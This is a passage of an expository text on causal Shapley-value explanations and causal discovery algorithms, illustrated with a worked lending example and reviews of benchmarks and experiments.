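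The asymmetric values are wrong in the last column. When neither input causes the other, there is no order to impose, so the method returns the conditional values and gives employment −0.4 even though it has no effect. Heskes and colleagues point out that an analyst can combine the two methods by restricting the order and setting the inputs by intervention. That gives (−0.8, −0.2) in the first column and (0, −1) in the other two.

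They also found that asymmetric Shapley values can change even when the data do not. For example, if a network outputs 1 when exactly one of two coin tosses is heads, each toss gets a score of 1/4 when the output is 1. If the analyst then adds an arrow of zero strength from the first toss to the second, the asymmetric scores change to 0 for the first and 1/2 for the second, while the causal Shapley values stay at 1/4 each.

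In the first column, the causal and conditional values are the same, so a reader can't tell from a score of −0.4 whether it is based on causal knowledge. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (Michiels, De Vos and Suykens, 2023) offers a partial remedy for analysts without a graph by splitting each conditional value into a direct part and a part that comes from correlation with other inputs. For employment, the direct part is 0 and the correlation part is −0.4.

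They argue that different people need different parts of the attribution. A defendant whose risk score depends on past offences but not on race should see the direct part, which shows that the model does not use race. A patient whose predicted risk of a heart attack depends on heart rate may also want to know how much obesity contributes, since losing weight could lower the heart rate. But this holds only if obesity affects heart rate, which the split cannot establish. Michiels and colleagues agree that causal relations would make better explanations, but they use correlations because causal knowledge is often missing.

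### Credit for arrows

With both asymmetric and causal Shapley values, giving more credit to a cause leaves less for its effects. Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020), in *Shapley Flow*, illustrate this with a model that predicts whether a pavement is slippery. The season affects rain and the use of a sprinkler, and both make the pavement wet. The model directly uses only the sprinkler and the wetness. Marginal Shapley values give the season no credit, even though changing the season would change the prediction. Asymmetric values give the season all the credit, even though turning off the sprinkler would also change the prediction. Causal Shapley values divide the credit, so the sprinkler's share shrinks only because the season is in the graph.

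One method gives credit to the graph's arrows. It compares the case being explained with a background case, and treats each arrow as a channel that passes on the current value of the variable at its tail. Every variable starts at its background value. The channels then open one at a time, in orders that follow paths through the graph, and each change in the output counts towards every arrow on the path that produced it. Averaging over the orders gives each arrow's credit. The total credit entering an intermediate variable equals the total leaving it.

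Suppose the applicant belongs to group −1 and we compare her with the market average. The arrow from savings to the score carries −1. Employment contributed −0.8 of this through its effect on savings, and the noise in her savings contributed −0.2. Half of the −0.8 came from her group, since 0.5 × (−1) × 0.8 = −0.4, and the other half came from the noise in her employment. The −1 no longer has to be divided between employment and savings. An auditor can also see that her group contributed −0.4 to the score, even though the bank computed it without knowing her group.

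Shapley Flow requires the analyst to supply the complete graph and an equation for every variable in it, much more than a partial order. Wang and colleagues tested it on health records of 9,932 people, using a graph they drew by hand and describe as an oversimplification. A model predicted survival from 18 measurements. For one person, conditional Shapley values gave age a score of −0.26, which suggested that age was protective, while the marginal value was 0.1 and the asymmetric value 0.16. The conditional score was negative because the person's other measurements, such as low magnesium, were typical of someone older, so adding the person's true age lowered the predicted risk. Shapley Flow showed both the direct effect of age and its effect through blood pressure.

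In Wang and colleagues' tests with linear models, Shapley Flow had zero error for both direct and indirect effects, while every other method got at least one of them wrong. This confirms that the software works, but it is little evidence of which method is better, because the correct answers were the effects that Shapley Flow is designed to compute. A realistic graph also has many arrows. Wang and colleagues displayed only the ten with the most credit, and an applicant might struggle to follow even that many.

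### From the score to the real outcome

A bank may want to explain an event that no software produced, such as a borrower's default. Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions*, consider a video streaming company that wants to know what makes customers stay. The company has records of discounts, sales calls and bug reports, but it can't rerun a customer with different values. Their do-Shapley values use

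$$v(T) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[Y \mid do(X_T = x_T)\bigr]$$

where Y can be a real outcome. If Y is a model's output, these are the causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues. Unlike cc-Shapley, do-Shapley also sets the input that it scores.

When Y is a real outcome, the analyst has to estimate what an intervention would do from data in which nobody intervened. A causal quantity is identifiable if the graph and the distribution of the recorded variables together fix its value. Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, give the example of an employee's salary, which depends on age, education and seniority. Age also affects education, so comparing the salaries of graduates and non-graduates would mix up the two. But if age is on record, the analyst can compare people of the same age and then average over all ages:

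$$\mathbb{E}[\text{salary} \mid do(\text{education})] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{age}}\bigl[\mathbb{E}[\text{salary} \mid \text{education}, \text{age}]\bigr]$$

The right-hand side contains only quantities that ordinary data can supply.

Hidden common causes can make it impossible to determine an attribution from the data, even when the analyst has the correct graph. Suppose that employment raises savings and that unrecorded family wealth raises both. If one extra unit of employment adds b units of savings, the applicant's attribution is (−b/2, −1 + b/2). But any b from 0 to 0.8 fits the recorded employment lengths and savings equally well, because family wealth can account for the rest of the correlation. The attribution could therefore be anything between (0, −1) and (−0.4, −0.6).

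### A million questions and one trained model

Computing do-Shapley values for n inputs may require answering 2ⁿ causal questions, one for each subset of the inputs. With twenty inputs, that is over a million questions. Each question can have its own formula, like the one for salaries, and each formula can require its own fitted models.

Parafita and colleagues replace all of these formulas with one structural causal model. They give it the known graph, use neural networks for the equations, and train it until it reproduces the distribution of the data. To answer a causal question, they set the relevant variables in the trained model, generate many artificial cases, and average the outcome. If a quantity is identifiable, any two models with the same graph and data distribution agree on it, so a model that fits the distribution gives the right answer even if its equations differ from the real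 ones.

In an experiment repeated 30 times on artificial data with known do-Shapley values, the models that fitted the data better also gave more accurate scores. A purely linear model did poorly, while flexible neural models came close to the correct values, even with a hidden common cause in the graph. Marginal Shapley values were far off, as expected, because they measure a different quantity.

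The calculation can be shortened by skipping sets of inputs whose value is already known from another set. In the lending example, employment can no longer affect the score once savings are fixed, so {E, S} must have the same value as {S}. An algorithm can find such redundancies in any graph. In simulations with up to 20 inputs, it was about ten times faster than evaluating every set and twice as fast as only storing and reusing repeated results. The gain was smaller in a single run with 100 inputs. Training the model took 16 seconds, but explaining one case took about 21 minutes with the algorithm and 26 without it. That is feasible for a disputed loan but slow for a bank that wants to explain every decision. The algorithm saves no time if every input affects the outcome directly.

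*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea further by listing all the sets of inputs with distinct values. For n inputs, the number of these sets ranges from roughly n to 2ⁿ, depending on the graph, and across 156 datasets it was often far below the maximum. An analyst who can evaluate all of them gets exact scores instead of estimates. The paper also proves that do-Shapley values are identifiable exactly when the effect of each input on its own is identifiable. With 20 inputs, the analyst therefore needs 20 checks instead of about a million, and can run them before training anything. In the experiments, the researchers treated graphs learned from the data as correct, so they measured the accuracy of the calculation but not of the graphs.

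When do-Shapley values are used to explain a real outcome, the inputs account only for what usually happens to people with those values. Suppose 5% of borrowers with a certain record default, and one borrower with that record defaults. The do-Shapley values explain how the record led to a 5% risk, which leaves 95 percentage points unexplained. Parafita and colleagues show that this remainder can be assigned to a noise term, which gives a single score to everything unrecorded. This works if the noise is simply added to the effect of the inputs and no hidden variable affects both the outcome and an input.

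### What made a difference in this case

Even a do-Shapley value averages over people who may respond differently from the person in question. Suppose the bank also refuses a second applicant, who has a long employment history (E = +1) but low savings (S = −1), and the outcome being explained is the loan itself. Across the whole market, setting employment to +1 raises the chance of a loan from 50% to 91%. Setting it after savings adds nothing, so the do-Shapley value of employment is about +20 percentage points, and it seems to have helped her a lot.

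But she was refused. Employment of +1 predicts savings of 0.8, so her noise term is −1.8, perhaps because she had large medical bills. With that noise term, she would have been refused with almost any employment length.

Lee and colleagues designed counterfactual Shapley values for cases like hers. These start from the natural total effect of a set of inputs T:

$$\text{NTE}(T) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\bigl[\,y - Y_{X_T = x'_T}\,\bigr]$$

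Here y is the actual outcome, x′ is the file of another person chosen at random, and the second term is what the outcome would have been in the same case if the inputs in T had taken that person's values. The counterfactual Shapley value uses the natural total effect as its value function. The second applicant would have needed employment of at least 2.25 to get the loan, and 1.2% of people have that. The natural total effect of her employment is therefore −1.2 points, and its counterfactual Shapley value is −0.6 points instead of +20.

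Counterfactual and do-Shapley values are equal for the first applicant's score because the score is linear and a change in employment has the same effect on everyone.

Lee and colleagues use sets of inputs because changing one input is sometimes not enough to show that it matters. If rain and a sprinkler both wet the grass, it stays wet unless both are removed. They compare against random people because explanations usually cite unusual causes. Oxygen is as necessary for a forest fire as the lightning that started it, but it gets little credit because it is present in nearly every alternative situation.

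They propose three requirements for a causal attribution:

- Admissibility: an input gets zero if changing it could not have changed the outcome in any situation consistent with what we observed.
- Explanatory power: an input gets a non-zero score whenever some admissible method would give it one. Without this requirement, a method that scored everything zero would pass.
- Normality: of two causes with the same effect, the more unusual one gets the larger score.

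Counterfactual Shapley values provably meet all three criteria, although they guarantee explanatory power only for almost all causal models. Do-Shapley values fail admissibility because they average over people whose situations are inconsistent with the case at hand.

Two image experiments compared counterfactual values with conditional and do-Shapley values. One used coloured handwritten digits whose hue was strongly correlated with the digit, except for zeros, which were white and had no visible hue. An ordinary classifier could use hue, and another received the images only in greyscale. Conditional values were identical for the two classifiers. Do-Shapley and counterfactual values both correctly gave hue no credit in the greyscale classifier. For white zeros in the ordinary classifier, do-Shapley values still gave hue credit, whereas the range of possible counterfactual values included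 zero.

The other experiment used photographs of faces and two classifiers that detect an open mouth. One was trained on ordinary data, and the other on data reweighted so that smiling and an open mouth were uncorrelated. For a photograph of a man smiling with his mouth closed, only the counterfactual values distinguished the two classifiers, and the score for smiling was close to zero for the one trained on reweighted data. This result is weaker evidence than the one for digits. A greyscale classifier cannot use hue, so its correct score for hue is certainly zero. Reweighting the data removes a reason to rely on smiles, but it doesn't guarantee that the classifier ignores them.

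The digit experiment produced ranges because data usually cannot determine a counterfactual Shapley value exactly. Even perfect experiments are not enough, as we saw with the treatment that might save half the patients and kill the other half. In the lending market, we could calculate the applicant's noise term because we knew the equation for savings. A bank that knows only the graph can at best calculate upper and lower limits, and if one is negative and the other positive, it cannot tell whether an input helped or hurt.

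### Dividing the credit among joint causes

Jung and colleagues proved that do-Shapley values are the only scores that meet four conditions. Two of the conditions are hard to dispute. The scores should add up to the total effect, and an input that never affects the outcome should get zero. The other two concern how to divide credit. Inputs with the same effects must get the same score, and the scores of any set of inputs must approximate that set's joint effect as closely as possible under some choice of weights. Frye and colleagues reject the equal-score condition when one input causes the other. An analyst can reject one of the conditions without being wrong about the causes, so the theorem does not show that do-Shapley values are the correct causal attribution.

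The lender in the earlier example gives 10 points to applicants with both a steady job and decent savings. Losing either removes all 10 points, so both are fully necessary, and no fact makes each responsible for exactly 5. With three such requirements, the Shapley value gives each a third of the points. The Banzhaf value, a rule from the study of voting power that weights all sets of other players equally, gives each a quarter and leaves the last quarter unassigned. Witter and colleagues note that their method works equally well with Banzhaf weights.

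*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that checks the credit records of men and rejects everyone else. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected. If the bank lends only to men with good credit, and gender and credit are unrelated, her do-Shapley values for gender and credit are equal. Her counterfactual Shapley values are also equal, because changing either one alone would not have got her the loan. Yet the bank never looked at her credit record, and most people would say it rejected her for being a woman.

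Urbaniak and colleagues propose a different score, which can hold intermediate events, such as the result of the credit check, fixed as they actually happened. In a version of the example with some randomness, gender scores 0.263 and credit 0.199. Without holding the result of the check fixed, credit scores higher, at 0.240 against 0.210 for gender. Their method gives the more convincing answer for Alice, but this depends on the analyst making suitable choices about which events to hold fixed, how to weight the combinations, and how to score the outcomes.

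Psychology may help with some of these choices. Heskes and colleagues cite theories that people judge causes by imagining several scenarios, which favours averaging over all orders. They also cite theories that people mostly blame the root cause in a chain of events, which favours adding causes before their effects. They recommend adding causes first only when there is a clear order in time, and they call for user studies.

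A bank can avoid part of the problem by also publishing the effects it used to calculate the attribution scores. If E causes S, setting the first applicant's employment to its actual value lowers her expected score by 0.8, and setting her savings, alone or together with employment, lowers it by 1. These numbers depend on the graph, but not on any rule for sharing credit. Both (−0.4, −0.6) and (−0.8, −0.2) can be calculated from them, so an applicant who objects to the bank's division can calculate another. With many inputs, the bank could publish only a selection, such as the effect of each input alone and of a few important pairs.

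## Can the causal graph be learned from data?

Asymmetric Shapley values, causal Shapley values and Shapley Flow all require a causal graph, so a bank that wants to use them needs a graph first. Causal discovery tries to infer the graph, or part of it, from data. Several algorithms provably recover as much of the graph as the data can determine, if certain assumptions hold and the sample is large enough. Tests on real data have been less encouraging, though discovery has had some successes where researchers could also run experiments.

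### The PC algorithm in the lending market

One of the oldest methods is the PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, who developed it. It relies on tests of whether variables are independent of one another. Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes (2019), in *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*, describe its steps:

1. Draw a line between every pair of variables.
2. Remove the line between any two variables that are independent. Then remove the line between any two that are independent once a third is held fixed, then once two others are held fixed, and so on.
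3. Look for variables that have lines to two others with no line between them. If the algorithm separated the outer two without holding the middle one fixed, the middle one is a collider, and both lines become arrows pointing into it.
4. Turn a remaining line into an arrow if the opposite direction would create a new collider or a cycle.

Suppose the bank has data only on employment length E and savings S. Their correlation is 0.8, so PC keeps the line between them. The later steps require a third variable, so they change nothing. PC returns E — S, a line without an arrowhead, because E → S and S → E are equally consistent with the test results.

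Now add the applicant's group, A. Its correlation is 0.5 with employment and 0.4 with savings, so no pair is independent. But 0.4 is exactly 0.5 × 0.8, and in this market that means group tells us nothing more about someone's savings once we know her employment length. PC therefore removes the line between A and S. It had to hold E fixed to separate them, so E is not a collider. Three graphs are left:

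- A → E → S
- A ← E ← S
- A ← E → S

They form a Markov equivalence class, the set of graphs that imply the same conditional independences. PC outputs the class as a single partly directed graph, in which a line gets an arrowhead only if it points the same way in every member. Here neither line gets one, because the direction of each varies within the class.

The bank also knows, though not from the data, that neither employment nor savings can change anyone's group. This rules out the two graphs with an arrow into A and leaves A → E → S, which also settles the direction of the arrow between employment and savings.

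PC can orient every arrow in some graphs from the conditional independence tests alone. For example, if two unrelated variables X and Y both affect Z, and Z affects W, PC uses the tests to identify Z as a collider, where the arrows from X and Y meet. It then orients the remaining arrow from Z to W, because an arrow from W to Z would create more colliders, which would contradict the test results.

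PC's conclusions depend heavily on each test. Suppose the bank has data on only 50 applicants, and by chance the correlation between group and savings in this sample is 0.25 instead of 0.4. The test then finds no dependence at the usual 5% level. (It will miss the dependence in about one in seven samples of this size.) PC removes the line between A and S before it has held E fixed, treats E as a collider, and returns A → E ← S. This graph wrongly shows savings causing employment, and any effect the bank estimates from it will reflect that error. In *How PC-based Methods Err* (2025), Faltenbacher, Wahl and colleagues analyse how such local errors spread through a whole graph.

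### A common cause that the bank did not record

PC also assumes causal sufficiency, meaning that no unrecorded variable is a common cause of recorded ones. Suppose an extra unit of employment adds only 0.5 units of savings, and that family wealth, which the bank doesn't record, raises both employment and savings enough to bring their correlation back to 0.8. The correlation between group and savings is now 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which no longer equals 0.5 × 0.8, so among people with the same employment length, members of group +1 have savings 0.4 standard deviations lower on average than members of group −1. The difference arises because employment is a collider, affected by both group and wealth. Someone from the disadvantaged group who has held a job for a long time probably had more family wealth to help her.

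Every pair of variables is now dependent, whether or not the third is held fixed, so PC keeps all three lines. Because the bank knows that nothing causes A, it can orient A → E and A → S, but it can no longer orient the line between employment and savings. The arrow A → S is false, and it suggests that group affects savings by a route that bypasses employment.

A related algorithm, Fast Causal Inference (FCI), allows for unrecorded common causes. It puts a circle at the end of a line when the tests do not determine what belongs there, and it draws a two-headed arrow between variables that must share an unrecorded cause. Suppose that employment does not affect savings and family wealth produces the whole correlation. Group and savings are then independent, and PC wrongly returns A → E ← S. FCI gives a correct but less informative answer. It also puts an arrowhead at E, but it leaves a circle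 at S, which means that savings may affect employment, something unrecorded may affect both, or both may be true.

FCI can sometimes rule out a hidden common cause too. In the original lending market, if family wealth had affected both employment length and savings, group and savings would have been dependent among people with the same employment length. They were independent, so FCI returns a plain arrow from employment length to savings when the user specifies that nothing causes group membership.

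### Scores, noise and continuous optimisation

Other methods rely less on independence tests. Greedy equivalence search (GES) starts from a graph with no arrows and scores each graph it considers, with a higher score for better fit and a lower one for greater complexity. It repeatedly adds the arrow that raises the score most until no addition raises it, then removes arrows for as long as doing so raises the score. With unlimited data, GES reaches the same equivalence class as PC under nearly the same assumptions.

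LiNGAM, short for "linear non-Gaussian acyclic model", can orient even a single pair of variables. Suppose savings are 0.8 times employment plus noise that is independent of employment. One can also fit the equation backwards, predicting employment from savings. If either employment or the noise is not normally distributed, the errors of the backward equation will depend on savings, which shows that its direction is wrong. If both are normal, the data fit both directions equally well. The noise in the lending market is normal, so LiNGAM has almost no information for choosing a direction. Glymour and colleagues argue that exactly normal noise should be rare in linear systems, but that the harder practical question is whether real noise is far enough from normal for the method to work.

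Searching graphs one by one soon becomes impossible, because ten variables allow about four billion billion graphs without cycles. Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, turned the search into a continuous optimisation problem. Their method, NOTEARS, puts the strengths of all possible arrows in a matrix W and minimises the squared error of the predictions, subject to

$$\operatorname{tr}\bigl(e^{W \circ W}\bigr) - d = 0$$

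where d is the number of variables and W ∘ W squares each entry. The left-hand side adds up the squared strengths around every possible loop, so it is zero only if the graph has no cycles. Standard optimisation software can then adjust all the arrows at once.

| Method | Main assumptions, besides no cycles | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| PC | Markov, faithfulness, no hidden common causes | An equivalence class |
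| FCI | Markov, faithfulness | A larger class that allows for hidden common causes |
| GES | Nearly the same as PC | An equivalence class |
| LiNGAM | Linear effects, at most one normal noise term, no hidden common causes | One graph |
| NOTEARS | Linear effects, noise terms of similar size, no hidden common causes | One graph |

### Asking experts and language models

The fact that nothing causes A came from outside the data, and researchers increasingly use language models to supply such facts. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on six published causal graphs, asking for each ordered pair of variables whether the first directly causes the second. The models wrongly answered yes for 40% of pairs in which the first variable affects the second only through others, and for 36% of pairs in which the second directly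 causes the first. In over 80% of these errors, the model gave a confidence of at least 80%.

In the lending market, the first kind of error would add an arrow from group to savings, the same false arrow that PC produced when family wealth was missing. Larger models did better on most of the graphs, but barely better on the largest. None of the models had more than 72 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the strongest current models. Kumar and colleagues recommend using a model's answers as weak evidence that needs checking.

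Language models may also have seen the benchmark graphs in training. Kumar and colleagues flagged this risk for five models, all on the same small medical graph. *DMCD* (2026) describes a method in which a language model proposes a graph from descriptions of the variables, and several probes found no sign that the model had memorised the answers. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) reduces the risk by testing on random graphs built from a database of causal claims. Its method treats possible arrows as assumptions that can be rejected when they conflict with other constraints.

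Asking an expert fewer questions may work better. Tench and Demeester (2026), in *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model-Averaging for Causal Discovery*, run eight discovery algorithms and consult a person or a language model only when too few of the algorithms agree. The algorithms find the lines between variables, and the expert mainly decides their direction, because people and language models are better at telling cause from effect than at telling causation from correlation. On clean artificial data, the combined method was significantly more accurate than GES in 27 of 28 settings and more accurate than a version of PC in 18 of 26. However, the expert in these experiments was simulated and answered correctly at a fixed rate. Kumar and colleagues' results suggest that a real language model's errors would be less random, because they are concentrated on indirect and reversed pairs.

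### When the assumptions fail

The causal Markov assumption states that once a variable's direct causes are held fixed, it is independent of everything it does not affect. Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, point out that this holds if a structural causal model with independent noise terms produced the data. But it can fail if the variables affect which applicants appear in the bank's data. Suppose half of all applicants have steady jobs and half have guarantors, independently of each other, and the bank lends to anyone with at least one of the two. If its data cover only borrowers, everyone in them without a steady job has a guarantor, compared with half of those with a steady job. Having a steady job and having a guarantor are therefore related in the data, although neither causes the other and they have no common cause.

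The faithfulness assumption fails when effects cancel. Kugler and colleagues give a set of equations that could describe a household:

$$\text{rent} = \text{wage} + \text{noise} \qquad \text{savings} = 2 \times \text{wage} - \text{rent} + \text{noise}$$

Suppose that wages and both noise terms are independent, normally distributed and have variance 1. Each extra unit of rent reduces savings by one unit. But people with high rents also tend to have high wages, which raise savings, and the two effects cancel exactly, so rent and savings are independent. PC immediately removes the line between them, treats wages as a collider, and outputs a graph in which rent and savings both cause wages. This graph omits the arrow from rent to savings and reverses the other two.

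Cancellation could even reproduce the lending data. Suppose employment has no effect on savings, and family wealth U has variance 1 and affects both:

$$E = 0.5A + 0.8U + \text{noise} \qquad S = 0.4A + 0.75U + \text{noise}$$

With noise variances of 0.11 and 0.2775, A, E and S have the same joint distribution as in the original market. Group and savings are again independent given employment, because the direct advantage of group +1 offsets its members' lower average wealth at each employment length. PC and FCI would both wrongly report that employment affects savings, and no statistical test on these three variables could reveal the error.

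Faithfulness is usually defended on the grounds that exact cancellation would have probability zero if the strengths of the effects were drawn at random. But no finite sample can distinguish exact cancellation from near-cancellation, as Soares, Koukorinis and colleagues (2026) note in *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption*. With 1,000 applicants, for example, a test at the 5% level will usually miss a correlation much below 0.06. Kugler and colleagues cite a proof by Uhler and colleagues that near-cancellations can make up a surprisingly large share of linear models, and that this share grows quickly with the number of variables and arrows. Faithfulness alone therefore cannot guarantee that any particular sample is large enough, and PC does not provide a margin of error for its graph.

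Soares and colleagues propose replacing exact independence with a less strict rule, under which a weak association limits how strong a causal effect can be. They learn how tight the limit should be from past experiments on similar questions. A lender could use this method only if it had such experiments.

The assumption that there are no cycles fails when having a job raises savings and savings also help people keep their jobs, for example by paying for car repairs. Dated records can often solve this problem, since savings in March may affect employment in April without creating a cycle. Some newer methods also allow cycles.

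A bank can check some of the requirements. It can test whether noise is normally distributed and whether effects look linear, and it usually knows how it selected the people in its data. FCI sometimes reveals a hidden common cause. Faltenbacher and colleagues compute "coherency scores" from the tests that PC has already run, which can expose errors and broken assumptions even when the true graph is unknown. But no check on observational data can establish that faithfulness and causal sufficiency hold in general. For example, the version of the lending market in which employment has no effect would pass all of these checks.

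### Benchmarks that gave away the answer

Because causal discovery methods rest on so many untestable assumptions, their record on test problems matters a great deal. Researchers mostly test them on simulated data, where the correct graph is known. In 2018 the NOTEARS method seemed to do remarkably well on such data. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) found in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* that the simulated data had been revealing the order of causes.

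In a typical simulation, each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus its own noise, with random weights between 0.5 and 2 in absolute value. Variance therefore tends to increase along the arrows. Reisach and colleagues define "varsortability" as the share of directed paths whose last variable has a higher variance than the first. It averaged more than 0.94 in their simulations, where 0.5 would mean that variance is uninformative about causal order. They then built a deliberately simple method that sorts the variables by variance and predicts each from those before it, and it performed as well as NOTEARS. When they rescaled every variable to the same variance, NOTEARS performed far worse and failed to recover even the equivalence class.

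This happens because NOTEARS minimises squared error, which depends on the units of measurement. For an arrow from E to S, the total error is the variance of E plus the variance of S that E doesn't explain, which is 36% of the variance of S when the correlation is 0.8. Suppose the standard deviation is 5 years for employment and £3,000 for savings.

| Unit for savings | Error for E → S | Error for S → E | Preferred arrow |
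|---|---|---|---|
| Thousands of pounds | 25 + 0.36 × 9 = 28.2 | 9 + 0.36 × 25 = 18 | S → E |
| Hundreds of pounds | 25 + 0.36 × 900 = 349 | 900 + 0.36 × 25 = 909 | E → S |

The bank could reverse the arrow in the learned graph by changing a variable's units. Putting all the variables on a common scale prevents this, but it does not make a simulation a neutral test, because correlations between neighbouring variables also tend to rise along a chain of causes. Varsortability was only 0.57 on real measurements of proteins in cells, so methods that benefit from it in simulations may lose that advantage in practice.

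Kugler and colleagues found that benchmarks can favour a method in other ways. They tested FLOP, an algorithm that can identify only an equivalence class of graphs, and picked one graph from the class at random. On random graphs with 50 variables, this was more accurate than a version of LiNGAM, even though LiNGAM's assumptions held and it should have been able to find the exact graph. Random graphs tend to have small equivalence classes, so the random pick affected few arrows. On simple chains of 50 variables, where the class contains 50 graphs, LiNGAM was more accurate.

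More broadly, Kugler and colleagues complain that the field has no shared standards for choosing between assumptions. Most researchers assume faithfulness, for instance, but few assume "covariance-faithfulness", a similar condition on correlations, even though neither implies the other and neither can be tested. Researchers treat rising variance as a flaw in simulations, though there is some evidence of it in real data and they could equally well assume it. Kugler and colleagues suspect that removing one such pattern from a benchmark always introduces another. They want researchers to vary each assumption gradually and report where their methods fail. For now, a bank and its critics could get different graphs from the same data, each correct under its own assumptions, with no agreed way to choose between them.

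### Light tunnels and company accounts

Some physical devices provide real data with a known causal graph. *The Causal Chambers* (Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann, 2024) presents two, a wind tunnel and a light tunnel with computer-controlled fans, lamps and sensors. In the light tunnel, GES and a method that uses interventions both found the strong linear effects of the main lamp. Both did poorly on the nonlinear effects of rotating the polarising filters and the weak effects of some small additional lights. In the wind tunnel, PCMCI+, a version of PC for time series, did about as well as random guessing, even though it was designed for this kind of data.

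*Beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) used the light tunnel to test how well methods find the root cause of an event when that cause is missing from the data. When the true cause was recorded, two existing methods scored 100% and 90%. When it was hidden, their scores fell by 50 and 21 points, while the score of a new method designed for hidden causes fell by only 2. The hidden version was also a harder task, because the methods had to find every variable that the missing cause directly affected.

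A lender's records are less tidy than the data from either device. *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data* (Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) introduced the closest test so far, a benchmark called CauFin. It follows 2,901 public companies in the United States over 31 quarters and records 71 types of corporate action, such as a change of personnel, and 11 items from financial statements, such as revenue and net income. Three annotators judged, without seeing the data, whether each type of action directly affects each item. Of the 651 pairs used for scoring, they labelled 222 direct and 429 not direct. They set aside another 130 as uncertain.

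The main score, "within action", is the probability that a method ranks an item the action directly affects above one it does not, so guessing would score 0.5. A second score, "within target", compares the different actions that might affect the same item.

| Method | Within action | Within target |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-correlation | 0.824 | 0.643 |
| LiNGAM for panel data | 0.700 | 0.506 |
| PCMCI+ | 0.650 | 0.548 |
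| Average change after an action | 0.646 | 0.571 |
| Linear Granger test | 0.620 | 0.579 |
| NOTEARS, nonlinear time-series version | 0.575 | 0.380 |
| MiTCD, a neural Granger method | 0.541 | 0.482 |
| NOTEARS, linear time-series version | 0.528 | 0.501 |

The Granger methods test whether one variable's past helps predict another. Cross-correlation and the average change are simple baselines that do not separate direct effects from indirect ones. Within action, cross-correlation clearly beat every discovery method, none of which scored above 0.700.

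Some items are affected by more actions than others, which can inflate the within-action scores. Ranking items by how often the annotators had linked them to other actions scored 0.860 without using any company data, and cross-correlation may owe part of its 0.824 to the same pattern. The within-target score removes this advantage. Cross-correlation still came first on that score, but by less than the margin of error, so the fairer conclusion is that the discovery methods did no better than a simple correlation.

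The data did contain something to find. A plain comparison of companies that took an action with companies that did not scored 0.658 within action, higher than in any of thousands of runs on scrambled data. Jonnalagedda and colleagues traced much of the difficulty to measurable properties of the data:

- **Rare actions.** An action had to occur about 752 times to give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation. Of the 71 actions, 40 occurred less often, and these accounted for 132 of the 222 direct pairs.
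- **Actions that come together.** For the typical action, 89% of occurrences fell in the same quarter as another action by the same company, which makes their effects hard to separate.
- **Extreme values.** Even after the researchers had trimmed the data, the top 1% of rows carried between 27% and 76% of each item's sum of squares.
- **Slow change.** Five of the 11 items behaved almost like random walks, so neighbouring quarters added little new information.

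The researchers also used the experts' graph to choose which causes to hold fixed for items that measure flows, such as income. If the graph is right, holding an item's other direct causes fixed should remove its association with actions that do not directly affect it. The score fell from 0.647 to 0.533, and at least 64% of the associations that should have disappeared remained. Discovery methods must infer what to hold fixed from the data, but on this panel even taking it from the experts' graph did not help. The graph may omit some causes, or unrecorded causes may affect the items.

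The labels are expert judgements about whether an accounting mechanism exists, and nobody verified them by experiment. The annotators were unanimous on only 95 of the 222 direct pairs. The researchers chose each method's settings using the same labels, so the scores are upper limits. PCMCI+ and an FCI-type method required too much computation to tune and were limited to holding at most two variables fixed at a time. The FCI-type method did not draw an arrow for any direct pair in 32 runs. The researchers stress that these results do not show the unrestricted algorithms would fail.

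Even so, a bank should expect similar problems. Redundancy, serious illness and divorce are rare in any one borrower's history and often occur together, and a few very rich customers can dominate the savings figures.

### Adding experiments

Interventions can settle questions that observation leaves open. If a donor gave money to randomly chosen applicants and they stayed in work no longer than the other applicants, savings would not be a cause of employment. The correlation between the two could still come from a hidden common cause, so the bank would also need an experiment that changed employment to find out whether employment affects savings.

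Biologists can run thousands of such experiments by suppressing one gene at a time and measuring how the others respond. *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference* (Sprengel and Velten, 2026) tested several methods on simulated cells in which each of ten genes was suppressed in turn. On a scale from 0 to 1 that mainly penalises false arrows, the two best methods scored 0.92 and 0.90, while simply comparing each gene's average activity with and without the intervention scored 0.80. The conditions were favourable, with large samples, strong interventions and no measurement noise.

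On real melanoma cells, the advantage disappeared. When the researchers used all 221 genes, no two methods produced graphs that shared more than 4.8% of the arrows found in either. The simple comparison of averages usually scored best, but this may be partly because of how the graphs were scored. Nobody knows the true network, so the researchers had to judge the graphs largely by which genes changed after an intervention, which is also what the simple comparison measures. It cannot show whether one gene affects another directly or through a third. Real gene networks also contain feedback loops, which two of the methods cannot represent.

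Newer methods are meant to work at a larger scale. In *Large-scale causal discovery using interventional data*, Brown, Morris and colleagues (2023) inferred a network of 788 genes from interventional experiments. *Latent causal diffusions for single-cell perturbation modeling* uses such experiments to try to separate direct effects from those that pass through other genes.

Causal discovery has also been useful for choosing which experiments to run. Glymour and colleagues describe a study by Stekhoven and colleagues of when the plant *Arabidopsis thaliana* flowers. Using data on 21,326 genes from only 47 plant samples, the researchers ran PC on 100 random halves of the data, estimated a minimum effect for each gene, and ranked the genes by how consistently they came near the top. Of the top 25 genes, five were already known to affect flowering time. The researchers were able to test nine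 of the others by growing mutant plants, and four of those also affected it. Four out of nine is a good result for choosing experiments, but it would be a poor one for telling people why they were refused a loan, because the other five genes had no such effect.

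## How far can an explanation built on a learned graph be trusted?

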